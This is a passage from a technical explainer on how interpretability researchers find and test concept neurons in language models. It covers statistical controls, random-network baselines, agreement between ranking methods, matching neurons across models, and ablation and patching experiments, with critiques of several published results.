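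*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method, called knockoffs. It tests features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For each feature, the software creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A feature counts as a find only if it is linked to the labels more strongly than its copy is, by a large enough margin. Features with no link of their own to the labels score below their copies as often as above them, so the number of features that score far below their copies gives an estimate of the number of false finds.

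According to the paper, researchers can report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. This overstates the guarantee, which limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the experiment, not the share in any particular list.

Knockoffs would also handle redundant neurons poorly. They test whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what all the other features provide. Neurons B and C in the earlier example predict tense almost perfectly, but because they are exact copies, neither adds information beyond the other, and the test would treat both as useless.

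### Choosing and testing on separate data

The useless neuron with an AUROC of 0.69 would average 0.50 on new examples. A useful neuron that ranked first would also tend to score lower, because part of its lead is usually luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Researchers have to set the test examples aside before ranking the neurons, because a ranking that uses them can inflate the probe's test accuracy even if the probe isn't trained on them. For example, a researcher could rank 348,160 useless neurons on all 200 examples, keep the best 30, and only then split the examples into training and test sets. If the neurons were independent and normally distributed, a linear probe on those 30 would get roughly 90% of the test examples right, although its accuracy on new data would be 50%.

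*Readable, Faithful, Used* tests its chosen locations on held-out data in two ways. It chooses locations using three prompt templates and scores them on a fourth. It also chooses them on half of the data and scores them on the other half, and repeats this 200 times. Its main results are the held-out scores.

A researcher can also test whether the list itself is repeatable by splitting the data in half, ranking the neurons separately on each half, and counting how many appear near the top of both rankings. Researchers have applied resampling tests to neurons associated with hallucination, for example. Neurons can still be useful when the overlap is low, because an L1 probe may choose neuron B on one half and C on the other and predict tense equally well both times. Even if the ranking is stable, the model may not use the neurons in it, and changing them can have the wrong effect on the model's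 output.

### Untrained networks as a null model

Shuffling the labels shows what a method would find if the labels were unrelated to the activations. Researchers can also run the whole method on networks with random weights to test whether the model had to learn anything to produce the result, which shuffling can't show.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity because they deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes applying the same interpretability method to B randomized networks and computing a p-value with the shuffling formula, with networks in place of shuffles. For a probe, the score could be its accuracy on test data. With five randomized networks, the lowest possible p-value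 is 1/6, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.

Results from real models can fail this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for sparse autoencoder features from trained and random models. It suggests that the text itself may already have a structure that random networks largely preserve, or that random networks may add such structure to their input.

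An untrained transformer is a hard baseline to beat when probing for properties of single words, such as tense. It usually assigns each token its own random vector, so a probe can recognize verbs that appear in both its training and test data and predict tense fairly well. If a probe does no better on a trained model, its accuracy is not evidence that the model has learned tense.

*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, adds a stricter comparison. Besides five untrained networks, it uses networks trained on other equations, which have learned something but not the solution in question. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these comparison networks.

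*PhysSAE* also shows that shuffling labels can make a test too easy. Its concepts vary smoothly over space and time, and shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed by a wide margin. Word labels have a similar problem. Suppose a neuron responds only to "published", which occurs 40 times in the data, always as a past-tense verb. Shuffling the labels of individual occurrences gives those 40 cases a mixture of labels, so the neuron's real score looks high by comparison. A control task instead gives all 40 the same random label, so the neuron often scores well by chance and its real score no longer looks unusual.

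### Whether different methods find the same neurons

Researchers have no list of the true past-tense neurons to compare a ranking with. Fan and colleagues proposed using agreement between methods instead, hypothesizing that neurons found by several methods are more informative. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and treated each of the 768 dimensions of a layer's output as a neuron. Each concept was a single tag, such as a part of speech.

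Each method received two scores. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard overlap between the method's top neurons and those of every other method. Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. NeuronVote also takes the order of the neurons into account. Each neuron gets points based on its position in the other methods' rankings, and the neurons with the most points form a consensus list. The score is the overlap between the method's top neurons and that list.

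The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

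All six methods agree with one another more than random lists do. But even at the highest AvgOverlap, 0.269, two lists of 30 neurons share only about 13.

Only particular pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, though the paper's abstract gives a more favourable impression by reporting that figure for the best methods. In BERT, these pairs were Probeless and the elastic net, at the 66% mentioned earlier, and the elastic net and L1, at up to 64%. Probeless and L1 overlapped by 55%, Probeless and intersection over union by at most 30%, and L2 by at most 29% with any other method. The Gaussian probe overlapped little with any of them.

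Fan and colleagues' detailed NeuronVote results for parts of speech in BERT don't support their statement that Probeless has the highest compatibility across all layers and models. The elastic net scores slightly higher at nine of the 13 levels. Probeless has a clearer advantage in the last layer, where it scores 0.515 and the elastic net falls to 0.391. In the last layer of RoBERTa, the L2 probe comes second with 0.510. Fan and colleagues suspect that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain many highly correlated neurons, which would suit L2.

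### What agreement between methods is worth

The argument for consensus is that methods with different assumptions should not make the same mistakes. Similarity of method can't explain all the agreement between methods. Fan and colleagues point out that Probeless agrees well with the elastic net, although only the elastic net trains a probe. Probeless agrees much less with intersection over union, although both work directly from activation values.

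Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, so they could vote for one another. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call such a group a "lobby". They tested how much the choice of voters matters by comparing Probeless and the elastic net under 15 panels drawn from the other four methods. Probeless scored higher with 12 of the panels, and the elastic net scored higher with the other three, all of which included the L1 probe. With L1 as the only voter, the elastic net scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449.

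A consensus score also penalizes any method that finds informative neurons the others miss. Fan and colleagues think a method finding an entirely different set is more a theoretical possibility than a practical one if the panel is large and varied. Redundancy makes different sets more likely than this suggests. If ten neurons carry the same information, two good methods could select different ones and score zero for agreement.

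Even very different methods can make the same mistake, because they all use the same labelled examples. If a neuron unrelated to the concept happens to reach an AUROC of 0.69 on those examples, it will also tend to have a large difference in averages and a high overlap with the concept, so several methods may rank it highly. If every past-tense verb in the data ends in "-ed", all the methods may agree on neurons that respond to the spelling rather than the tense. Agreement between methods is therefore better evidence when each method uses its own sample of examples.

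Antverg and Belinkov also measured how many of the top 100 neurons, out of 768, were shared by a linear probe, a Gaussian probe and Probeless. Three random lists of 100 would share 100³ / 768² ≈ 1.7 neurons on average. The three methods shared more than that in all 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. This would mean little for a single combination, since three random lists share two or more neurons about half the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the result in all 156, but the result doesn't show that the overlap is large.

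### The same attribute in different languages

In a multilingual model, a researcher can also repeat the search for the same grammatical attribute in a different language. The examples are then all new, so a neuron that ranked highly in one language because of an accident in the sample is no more likely than other neurons to rank highly in the other.

Antverg and Belinkov compared neuron rankings across languages in multilingual BERT. When they used the Probeless method to rank layer 7 neurons for grammatical number, the top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 neurons in common. Two random lists would share about 13 and rarely more than about 19, so chance can't explain the overlap. Probeless gave the most consistent lists across languages, and the Gaussian probe gave almost no overlap.

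The overlap may mean that multilingual BERT uses many of the same dimensions for number in both languages. It may also arise because Probeless favours neurons with large values, which may be the same neurons for every language and attribute. A useful control is to compare number in Spanish with a different attribute in French, such as tense. If those lists also share 70 neurons, the overlap is not specific to number.

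The XLM-R results suggest that this control matters. In that model, Probeless lists overlapped at least as much as chance would predict for every pair of combinations, and usually more, even when the attributes differed. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that some neurons encode several attributes. Neurons with unusually large values could also account for part of the overlap.

They suggest that the Gaussian probe's inconsistency across languages may be a weakness. The inconsistency may also come from the probe's greedy search, which tends to select only one of several similar neurons. Small differences between the Spanish and French data could then determine which one it selects.

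### Neurons that recur in other models

A list of neuron numbers from one model can't be used to find the same neurons in another, even if both have the same design and training data. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 500 in one training run has no special relationship to unit 500 in the next. To find out whether a neuron recurs, researchers have to search the other model for one that behaves the same way.

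Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, look for matching hidden units across language models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They run about 10 million tokens of text through two models and compute the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. If two units are each other's closest counterparts, they count as a match and are called Rosetta neurons. When the two models tokenize text differently, the researchers average activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share.

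Matched units can be at different depths in different models. One unit in layer 0 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, matches a unit in layer 9 of GPT-2.

The clearest test compares two versions of the same Pythia model trained with different random seeds.

| Model size (parameters) | Hidden units | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
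| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Training produces most of the matches, since untrained networks of the same sizes have at most 143. In the largest model, the number of matches fell from 9,770 after 1,000 steps to 3,787 after 10,000, then rose to about 5,200 by 25,000 steps and stayed near that level.

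Larger models have more matched units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern between different families of models, where doubling the number of hidden units multiplies the number of matches by about 1.4 to 1.6.

As a comparison, they also shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, so that the correlations paired unrelated tokens. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. This is far fewer than if all the accidental correlations were independent, in which case about half of all the units would have a mutual match by chance. The number is presumably so low because a few units with extreme values are the closest counterparts of thousands of others.

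Most hidden units in the 410-million-parameter model have no match, but most published neurons could still recur, because units that rank highly for a clear concept may be matched more often than the rest. Dravid and colleagues suggest that a unit recurs when a single feature dominates it, while units that combine many features do so differently in each model. If so, a second model could encode past tense just as well without any single unit that matches the first model's past-tense neuron.

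Recurrence also doesn't reveal what a neuron responds to. In larger Pythia models, the matched units responded more to code and mathematics. One matched unit in the larger Pythia-6.9B seemed to respond to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues had identified it on general text, then used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a separate collection of code in several programming languages, where it scored an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched unit that had also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This is a strong result for that one neuron because the test used new data, but comparing two neurons can't show that matched neurons are generally more reliable.

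The matching could also help check a ranking of neurons for a chosen concept. For example, a researcher could rank the neurons for past tense separately in two models and see whether the top neurons in one have counterparts near the top in the other.

### Consistency across inputs

A neuron can rank highly on average because of a few extreme examples, which a new sample may not include. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a score meant to favour neurons that contribute steadily. It covers the hidden units of feed-forward blocks and the individual numbers that the attention heads produce.

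Every neuron supplies a piece of the vector that its part of the layer adds to the running total. RACE measures how far each piece points in the direction of the whole:

contribution = (activation × output weights) · (direction of the whole update)

The contributions of all the neurons add up to the length of the update. RACE then averages a neuron's contributions over many tokens and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

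score = average contribution − t × uncertainty of the average

Here t sets the level of confidence, 95% by default, and negative scores become zero. Suppose one neuron contributes about 0.5 on each of 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second contributes 50 on a single token and nothing on the other 99. Both average 0.5, but with the default settings the first neuron scores about 0.47 and the second scores zero.

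However, the margin shrinks as the number of tokens grows, because it measures uncertainty about the average and not variation between tokens. One test used 98,560 tokens from a model's answers to 378 programming problems. In a sample that size, a neuron that contributes 50 on 1% of tokens and nothing on the rest would score about 0.47, almost as much as a neuron that always contributes about 0.5. On large samples, the score may hardly distinguish steady neurons from irregular ones. The formula also treats every token as independent, but tokens from the same answer are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

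Wang and colleagues report that the top 1% of neurons stayed almost the same, with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.98, when they changed the score's starting assumptions. Those assumptions should have little influence with so many tokens, so this is weak evidence about whether other programming problems would give the same neurons. They also varied the number of problems, but they measured the effect of switching off the neurons found with each set of problems, not how much the lists of neurons overlapped. The results were erratic for small sets of problems and best with all 378.

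To test directly whether the same neurons would be found again, a researcher could score the neurons on many different samples of problems and count how often each one reaches the top 1%. This would take relatively little compute. In the 4-billion-parameter model that was profiled, calculating the contributions added about 63% of the model's normal compute, while two gradient-based methods added about 144 times the normal compute.

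A neuron that contributes steadily to code may also contribute steadily to other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for mathematics, code and general text. Of the neurons on at least one list, 26.4% in attention and 8.5% in feed-forward blocks were on all three, so these shared neurons could make up as much as about half of each attention list and about a fifth of each feed-forward list. To find neurons specific to code, Wang and colleagues therefore removed those that also ranked highly on a set of Wikipedia articles. Any ranking for a single concept needs a similar comparison, because neurons that matter for all text will reappear every time the search is repeated.

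## What happens when the chosen neurons are changed

A neuron can predict a concept well, and appear in every repeat of the search, without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model is running and compare the new output with the original. The result depends heavily on the new value they choose.

### Choosing the new value

The most common intervention is zero ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero. There is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model". Neuron A in the earlier worked example averages 10 on past-tense verbs and 8 on other verbs. Setting it to zero removes the small difference between the two classes, but also removes a constant of about 9 that later layers may depend on.

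Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some reference text. Neuron A's average is 9, so this holds its activation at 9 and removes only the variation around it. Zeroing removes both the average and the variation, so *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the model depends on the head in some way.

A neuron's average value can also be unnatural. Neuron B stays close to 0.5 on past-tense verbs and close to −0.5 on the others, so its average is 0, a value it almost never takes. Resampling ablation avoids this by using the neuron's value on another input. But if the researcher draws the values for B and its exact copy C from different inputs, B may be 0.5 while C is −0.5, which never happens in the unaltered model.

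Ablation only removes information, while some other interventions are meant to produce a particular new output. Shifting changes a neuron's activation by the difference between its averages on two classes, so moving B from past tense to non-past means subtracting 1. Patching copies activations from a chosen input, such as the same sentence in the present tense. Scaling multiplies the activation by a constant, which strengthens or weakens the neuron's contribution.

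Replacing a neuron's activation can harm the model in two ways. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama explain in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that the model loses the information in the neuron, and later layers receive values unlike those they normally get. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, an open model that normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% with activations taken from random text. The same neurons were replaced each time, so the gap of more than 20 points comes from the replacement values.

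An intervention that works as intended may still push the model's internal states outside their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common methods, including shifts along a difference between averages, do this even when the model's behaviour is accurate.

Zeroing neurons can also produce convincing evidence for the wrong conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 hidden units for their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected units also had an effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

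But when Yavuz gave the 12 units the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations hardly vary between questions, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation from their average of 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the units carry information about any particular capital. A researcher who had used only zeroing and a random control might have called them capital-city neurons.

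The code may also change something the researcher didn't intend. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to code the removal of one attention head, which is to zero part of the attention module's final output. The module has mixed the heads together by then, so the code removes a bit of every head.

### Removing neurons from a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues tried zero ablation in 2018 on LSTM translation models with about 2,000 neurons. They removed neurons in order of cross-model correlation, which ranks a neuron highly if a separately trained model contains one that behaves like it. They measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, compared with about 0.5 for the bottom 50. Language models showed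 the same pattern.

The researchers also ranked the neurons of a single model by variance and by distance from the mean. These rankings shared fewer than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and removing neurons in these orders harmed translation less. So comparing models found neurons that translation depends on, most of which simple statistics from one model would have missed.

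Dalvi and colleagues then removed neurons in the order given by probes for parts of speech and for semantic tags. This hurt translation less than removing neurons from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. They had expected this, because a neuron that matters for parts of speech need not be among the most important for translation as a whole.

This last result is weak evidence that the model uses the neurons for grammar. The comparison was with removing the neurons that seemed least important, and removing a random set might well have done more damage than that. Any kind of error also lowers BLEU. If a top neuron for parts of speech also tracks word position, removing it could scramble the word order while leaving the grammar of each word intact.

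### Changing a word's grammar and nothing else

Antverg and Belinkov designed a test that separates the intended error from all the others. They ran multilingual BERT on English, Spanish and French text. For every word that had the attribute being studied, such as tense, they changed the top k neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12. The remaining layers processed the changed vectors, and the model predicted a word at each position. The model could see every word, so without an intervention it only had to reproduce the word it had read.

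They recorded the error rate, which is the share of words that the model got wrong after the intervention. They also recorded "correct lemma, wrong value", which is the share of all predictions that kept the word's lemma, or dictionary form, but changed the attribute. When the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. Changing it to "make" does not, because that is also present tense, and neither does changing it to "prepared", which is a different verb.

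Zeroing was ineffective. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When errors appeared, few were of the intended kind. The model mostly produced common words such as "and" and "if", or meaningless punctuation after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed. Reversing the ranking sometimes gave better results.

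They had more success with shifting, using the formula

new value = old value + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

The coefficient α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and declines to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 using separate data, after finding that lower values produced few intended errors and higher values also produced more unintended ones.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking produced intended errors in 37% of cases and errors of any kind in 49%. About a quarter of the errors were unintended, so these neurons also affect other properties of the word. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced intended errors in 0% of cases and errors of any kind in 1%.

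The next table gives the share of intended errors at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in parentheses.

| Attribute | Layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
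| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless has the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and the linear probe has the highest in the other five. Some attributes hardly change, whichever ranking is used. For English number, the best result is 17%.

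The order was different in the prediction tests, where Probeless usually came last and the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it, and that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses.

The comparison may favour Probeless, though. With two labels, Probeless scores each neuron by the difference between its two class averages, and the shift moves the neuron in proportion to the same difference. At equal coefficients, the shift would move neuron A, which Probeless ranks first, twice as far as neuron B. For any k, Probeless therefore picks the k neurons that this intervention moves furthest. In most cases, the linear ranking overlaps with Probeless more than the Gaussian ranking does, so the same bias could explain why the linear ranking came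 second.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear ranking produced more of the intended errors than Probeless for English tense in all three layers. In XLM-R, the other multilingual model, the two methods were close. Probeless was ahead in 11 combinations, the linear ranking was ahead in eight, and they tied in five. A fairer test would move every set of neurons by the same total distance.

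Zeroing may have failed partly because it changed the neurons' values so little, which complicates the comparison with shifting. If neuron B were top-ranked, shifting would take its value on a past-tense verb from 0.5 to −7.5, far outside its normal range, while zeroing would change it by only 0.5. Because the model received every word as input, the experiment shows which neurons it uses to reproduce a word's tense or gender. These may differ from the neurons it uses to set the tense of text it generates.

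### Seven ranking methods on larger models

In a July 2026 audit of five models, Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking rows of weight matrices. For each ranking, they zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured the damage, then did the same with the highest-ranked rows. If a ranking reflects what the model uses, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

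They measured harm mainly by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next one, so lower is better. The difference between the two deletions is the validity gap:

validity gap = perplexity without the top rows − perplexity without the bottom rows

Two of the methods rank rows at random or by the size of their weights. Wanda multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs, and mean activation uses the average size of the row's output. The remaining three are integrated gradients, relevance propagation and a consensus of those two. Eswar and colleagues also checked stability, by correlating the scores from eight text samples with the scores from 128. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B when they removed 30% of the rows:

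| Method | Rank correlation | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |

The two most stable methods are by far the worst at finding rows the model doesn't need. Removing the rows that Wanda ranks as least important raises LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity above about 128,000, which is the perplexity it would have if it guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

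Wanda's stability is expected because the size of the weights doesn't depend on the text, and the typical size of the inputs varies little between samples. A ranking by weight size alone would have a correlation of 1 between samples, regardless of what the rows do in the model. Stability tests are still useful for detecting rankings that depend on chance, but they can miss errors that a method repeats on every sample.

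The validity gap hides much of this difference. The gap is about 616,000 for Wanda and 1.4 million for integrated gradients, which makes Wanda look less than half as good. But deleting the bottom rows left a perplexity of 360,083 with Wanda and 97.8 with integrated gradients. Once perplexity exceeds the size of the vocabulary, the model is already useless and further increases matter little, so the two perplexities behind each gap are more informative separately. Even the best deletion did serious damage. Without the consensus method's bottom rows, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight standard tasks, compared with about 28% for random performance.

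A ranking might also do well just by finding the right layers. To check this, Eswar and colleagues deleted as many rows from each layer as a ranking had selected, but chose the rows at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, against 97.8 for the method's own choices, so the choice of rows mattered. With the counts from relevance propagation, random rows gave 459, better than the 830 for the method's own choices. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls only with the consensus method, which beats them, but the second result suggests that relevance propagation's performance came mostly from its choice of layers.

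A similar intervention made models decline more harmful requests. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, changing the rows selected by relevance propagation raised the refusal rate for crime-related requests to 93%, compared with an average of 26% for random rows in the same layers. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, but changing either set could produce refusals.

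### Neurons for particular languages

To claim that neurons are specific to a concept, a researcher has to show that changing other neurons by a similar amount doesn't have the same effect. Changing neurons specific to French, for example, should also leave the model's performance in other languages mostly intact. Studies of multilingual models can test both, because each language provides a comparison for the others.

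The clearest results come from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). It compares the full distribution of each hidden unit's activations in seven languages and selects units whose values in one language hardly overlap with those in the others. The researchers then replaced each selected unit's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much less probable the correct tokens became.

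In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the chosen neurons raised negative log-likelihood by an average of 1.198 in the target language, so the typical probability of a correct token fell to about 30% of its former value. In the other languages the average increase was 0.006, which lowered that probability by less than 1%. Accuracy on a reading test fell by 4.9 points in the target language, from an average of 47%, and stayed almost the same in the others. Guessing on this test gives 25%.

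The selected units have very different averages in different languages, so the intervention changes their values a lot. As a control, the researchers changed random units from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Changing these units produced an increase of only 0.013, both in the target language and in the others. Antverg and Belinkov's comparison lacks this kind of control. The result is strong evidence that the effect depends on which units the researchers changed.

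Chinese was an exception. Replacing the units for Chinese alone had almost no effect, because 93% of the Chinese-associated units in Llama-3.1-8B also belonged to other languages, most often Japanese. Changing the units for Chinese and Japanese together made correct tokens much less probable in both languages. The researchers attribute this to the characters the two languages share.

A set of neurons that passes every test for a language may have more to do with its script than with its grammar. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) searched for language neurons in both normal and shuffled text. In two Llama models, zeroing the neurons found in both searches did the most damage, far more than zeroing random sets of the same size, and in Hindi it disrupted how the model put pieces of words together. Zeroing the neurons found only in normal text, where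 order matters, had weaker effects.

The evidence for other language neurons is weaker. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used relevance propagation to find hidden units for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B, then set them to zero. They used a different multiple-choice test for each language, so the percentages of correct answers in the table can be compared only within a column.

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
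|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same size as the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Zeroing the English set lowered the Vietnamese and English scores by about a quarter each, so the set is not specific to English. Zeroing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while zeroing a random set of the same size lowered it by 3.0. Le and Li write that their method consistently scores higher than random sets on their measure of language specificity, but for Chinese they report 0.08 for the method and 0.15 for the random set.

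The Vietnamese set is much less specific than the raw scores make it look. It looks the most convincing because changing it lowered the score by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese. But guessing gives 25% on these four-option tests, so the Chinese score had little room to fall further. The change removed all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, half of it in English and two thirds of it in Chinese.

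### Neurons for programming languages

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, ran a similar test with programming languages. They scored each neuron in the attention and feed-forward parts by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the gradient of the model's error. They assigned a neuron to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They then zeroed each language's neurons and counted how many of a set of programming problems the model could solve in three attempts.

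| Neurons zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| 315 at random | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| 4,656 at random | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |

Zeroing the Go set, which is 0.02% of the model's neurons, removed nearly all of the model's ability to write Go. It barely affected Java or Python, although the C++ score fell by about a fifth. Zeroing the random set had little effect on Go.

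The Python set did nearly as much damage to JavaScript as to Python, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the two scripting languages are related inside the model. But in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the Python set lowered the JavaScript score only from 98.2% to 97.0%, while a random set of the same size lowered it to 82.3%. The Python score fell from 76.8% to 43.9% with the Python set and to 54.9% with the random set. Much of the damage to Python in that model could therefore come from losing so many neurons, whichever they were.

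Large interventions tend to damage the model's overall performance. Yin and colleagues also found a set of 12,087 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to matter for every language, and zeroing it reduced all five scores to zero. But zeroing the same number of random neurons, under 1% of the total, cut the scores by between 54% and 77%. Without this comparison, a reader might attribute the whole drop to the chosen neurons.

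The method used to select neurons made a large difference. Yin and colleagues first tried an existing method that selects neurons only by how often they are active in each language. Zeroing the neurons it selected for Python cut the Python score by 8% and the JavaScript score by 36%, and zeroing those it selected for Java slightly improved the Java score. Selection methods that use gradients have an advantage in these tests, because a gradient already estimates how much changing a neuron would affect the output.

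### What sufficiency, specificity and necessity require

A set of neurons is sufficient for an effect if changing the set produces it. Testing this requires predicting what the output should become, because general damage also changes the output. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked models questions that take two steps to answer, such as one about *The Lion King* whose correct answer is "Scar". The first step is to identify the main character, Simba. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 hidden units from a question about the main character into the two-step question, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Simba".

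Across three small models, this kind of patching made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random units never did. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably. Part of the effect is therefore disruption, and the 12 units may not carry only the intermediate answer.

To show that an effect is specific to the chosen neurons, researchers need to compare them with many random sets of the same size and distribution across layers, preferably ones that the intervention changes by a similar amount. As in prediction tests, the comparison has to use data that played no part in the selection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did this with 1,000 random draws. Its five selected attention heads clearly had more effect than the random ones, but the evidence that they were specific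 to the task was not robust. A larger effect than random sets shows that the heads matter for something, but researchers have to test them on other tasks to find out whether that something is mainly this task.

Necessity is the hardest to establish, because a set of units is necessary only if the effect cannot occur without it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. In the *Lion King* example, four units were enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it, so neither was necessary. A search beyond the 12 selected units might have found more alternatives.

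Many papers call neurons "necessary" in a weaker sense, meaning that removing them substantially changes the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tests for this by zeroing a group of neurons. It calls a group sufficient if the model still makes the same prediction with nearly all the other hidden units in the same layers set to zero. A group of six units in Llama-3.1-8B passes both tests. These units make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect because the other five still push the prediction the same way, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

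For the same reason, a failed ablation doesn't show that the model never uses a neuron. In the study of seven languages, an older method found 61 English neurons. Replacing their activations with their averages over the other languages didn't measurably damage the model's English. But when the researchers set those neurons to their English averages, and the neurons for the language of the prompt to their averages in other languages, Llama-3.1-8B wrote in English 97% of the time. The English neurons may well help switch the model into English, even though it can write English without them.

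## Hallucination neurons: one claim examined several times

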